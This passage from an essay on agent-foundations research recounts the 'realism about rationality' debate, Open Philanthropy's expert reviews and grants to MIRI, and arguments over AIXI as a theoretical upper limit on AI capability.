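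MIRI later added software and experiments to its work on the same confusions, as Soares (2018) describes in *2018 update our new research directions*. He wrote that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction or functional decision theory probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either.

### Is rationality like momentum or fitness?

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo challenged what he called "realism about rationality", an assumption he saw behind this work. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate, dates the phrase to September 2018 and says that people don't even agree on what the disagreement is about.

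Ngo compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in one short equation. Biologists also need the concept of fitness, but nobody can write a simple equation that gives an animal's fitness from its basic traits, because fitness depends on the animal's whole body and environment. Ngo suspected that intelligence is more like fitness, since it looks messy in people, animals and neural networks. He said his essay mainly explained this view and didn't try to prove it.

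He didn't count AIXI as a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, for the same reason he didn't count physics as a simple and powerful description of biology. Every animal obeys the laws of physics, but someone who knows only those laws knows very little about animals.

One commenter supported the doubt with the example of multiplying two square tables of numbers. The usual method takes about eight times as long when the tables double in width. A cleverer method takes only about seven times as long but is more complicated, and the fastest known methods in theory are far more complicated still. Good algorithms may therefore be less simple than the definition of the task. Chess programs fit this pattern, since perfect play has a short definition but Deep Blue was a long program.

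Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, replied that his view was closer to "rationality is like fitness" and that the difference hardly mattered. Biologists study fitness even though it is messy, and the theory of evolution explains similarities across all living things. He hoped for a comparable theory of agents. He also objected to Ngo counting logical induction as a theory of perfect rationality, because its main contribution is to make ideal reasoning more bounded.

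Ngo then conceded that a theory might eventually explain what intelligence is, but wrote that the idea of *perfect* rationality might still make no sense. The idea of "perfect fitness" doesn't seem to make sense either, since an animal that lived forever and had unlimited offspring wouldn't teach a biologist much. He doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by studying such extreme cases, and thought researchers should start from how actual intelligence works.

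This version of the objection applies less directly to AIXI, whose definition makes sense once someone chooses a reference machine and a lifetime. But Leike and Hutter's results give the objection some support. If that choice can make the "perfect" agent press the wrong button forever, then AIXI's definition doesn't identify one ideal that all intelligent agents approach.

Another critic questioned whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to build on. A programmer who writes "x + y" can ignore the circuits that add the numbers because addition almost always works as expected, so engineers can build search engines on many layers of simpler parts. Evolutionary theory explains why bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, but the critic doubted that anyone could build many layers of further inventions on such an imprecise theory. Demski answered that a good argument for a system's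 safety, like one in computer security, needs only a few assumptions that are very likely to be true, not a precise model of everything. The critic replied that those assumptions still have to be about the system people actually build.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, defended the search for a general theory more strongly. She described science as a tower with simple, general theories at the bottom and messier, more specific ones above. Which theories engineers need depends on the danger. Aircraft designers seldom need particle physics, but they need electromagnetism to protect an aircraft from lightning. Kosoy argued that the danger from AI comes from a very general property of agents, that pursuing an imperfect measure of a goal too hard can defeat the goal itself. Understanding this danger therefore requires the theories at the bottom of the tower, where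 she placed AIXI and theories of limited computation.

The theorem by Cohen and colleagues gives Kosoy's argument some support. It shows that a whole class of agents will eventually destroy or incapacitate themselves, which no experiment on one agent could show. However, the theorem only gives a reason for caution about one standard of good behaviour, and doesn't show how to build a safe system.

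Ngo has since written that his position had moved dramatically over several years, and that he now held something very close to the view he had criticised in his 2018 essay. His change of mind matters less than the arguments.

### How outside experts judged the work

In 2016, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked experts to assess MIRI's research. MIRI submitted four papers and an unpublished result on logical induction, all of which it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each paper in detail, and it commissioned further reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, also spent about 100 hours studying how the research might make AI safer. The advisers and staff met for a day to compare their views.

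The reviewers generally found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper on how a proof-checking system can reason about itself. Its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers judged the total output comparable to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

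Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It said the grant partly reflected other benefits of MIRI's work, such as its early writing on how to give AI systems the right goals.

The review had weaknesses as a test of the theory. No outside expert assessed logical induction, because MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked for confidentiality. A member of MIRI's staff later noted that Open Philanthropy had left out *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, the only paper MIRI had submitted that was written for academic readers. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics the longest, was among the most optimistic, so the others may have missed something.

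Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) published assessments of the three finished papers. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, called them a "very valuable record" of how experts responded. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had much more time to discuss the work. If that prediction was sound, their reaction was weak evidence against the research. But it also implies that the papers were likely to fall short of Guest's standards, which require a theory to be understandable to interested outsiders.

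A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of similar standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement.

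The second grant doesn't show that the first review was wrong, because the enthusiastic reviewer assessed logical induction, which none of the external reviewers had assessed in 2016. The review also left open whether the research was useful. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of most of the advisers' arguments, and claimed only that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. Logical induction had impressed one leading expert as mathematics, but that doesn't show it would help anyone build a safer system.

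### AIXI as an upper limit

AIXI now has a textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Marcus Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt. Genewein and colleagues recommend it for its account of open problems and recent developments. A textbook shows that a subject has enough definitions and theorems to teach, although Hutter, who co-wrote this one, also invented AIXI.

In *From AGI to ASI*, first published in June 2026, Genewein and colleagues place AIXI at the top of a scale of AI capability. Human-level AI performs about as well as a typical person on most mental tasks. Superintelligent AI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. AIXI is the limit that ever more capable systems could approach but never reach.

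AIXI is a learning method, so its proper counterpart is the network design and training method that produced a language model, rather than the trained model. Comparing AIXI with the trained model would require giving AIXI the same training data. Even then, a specialised method might do better on a particular set of tests. AIXI is certain to do better only as the tests broaden towards all computable tasks.

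That condition weakens the comparison for anyone who cares mainly about tasks that matter to people. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the measure to such tasks, but this would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. They describe their use of the Legg-Hutter score as "not literal". They use it to support the general idea that intelligence comes in degrees and has a theoretical maximum, not to calculate how intelligent any particular system is.

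They also list physical limits on intelligent machines, which work more like Shannon's. For example, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. An engineer can compare a real chip's energy use with that figure, whereas AIXI provides no such figure for intelligence.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that AIXI theory has arguably not been the main influence on modern AI, and that simple approximations of AIXI would need very rapidly growing computing power to improve steadily. They estimate that effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold each year. For AIXI*tl*, one such approximation, each extra bit of program length doubles the work, so a tenfold increase lets it consider programs only about 3.3 bits longer. Going from 100 bits to 1,000 would take about 270 years of such growth.

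They see a more promising connection in the way developers train language models. Training a large network to predict varied data could, in principle, bring it closer to Solomonoff's ideal predictor. Recent theorems, including Kim and Lee's, show that prediction can provide most of what an AIXI-like agent needs. Developers would then add planning, as many already do when they let a model search for answers or act in several steps. On this view, AIXI is a reason to expect that current methods could achieve a great deal.

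Genewein and colleagues call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". Current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and reliable planning, and the theory doesn't determine whether larger models will overcome these problems. Developers adopted large-scale prediction because it worked, before theorists connected it to AIXI. To show that AIXI can guide practice, its supporters would need to derive a design choice from the theory before developers found it by experiment. Genewein and colleagues accept that people may build superintelligent systems before anyone has connected the theory to deep learning.
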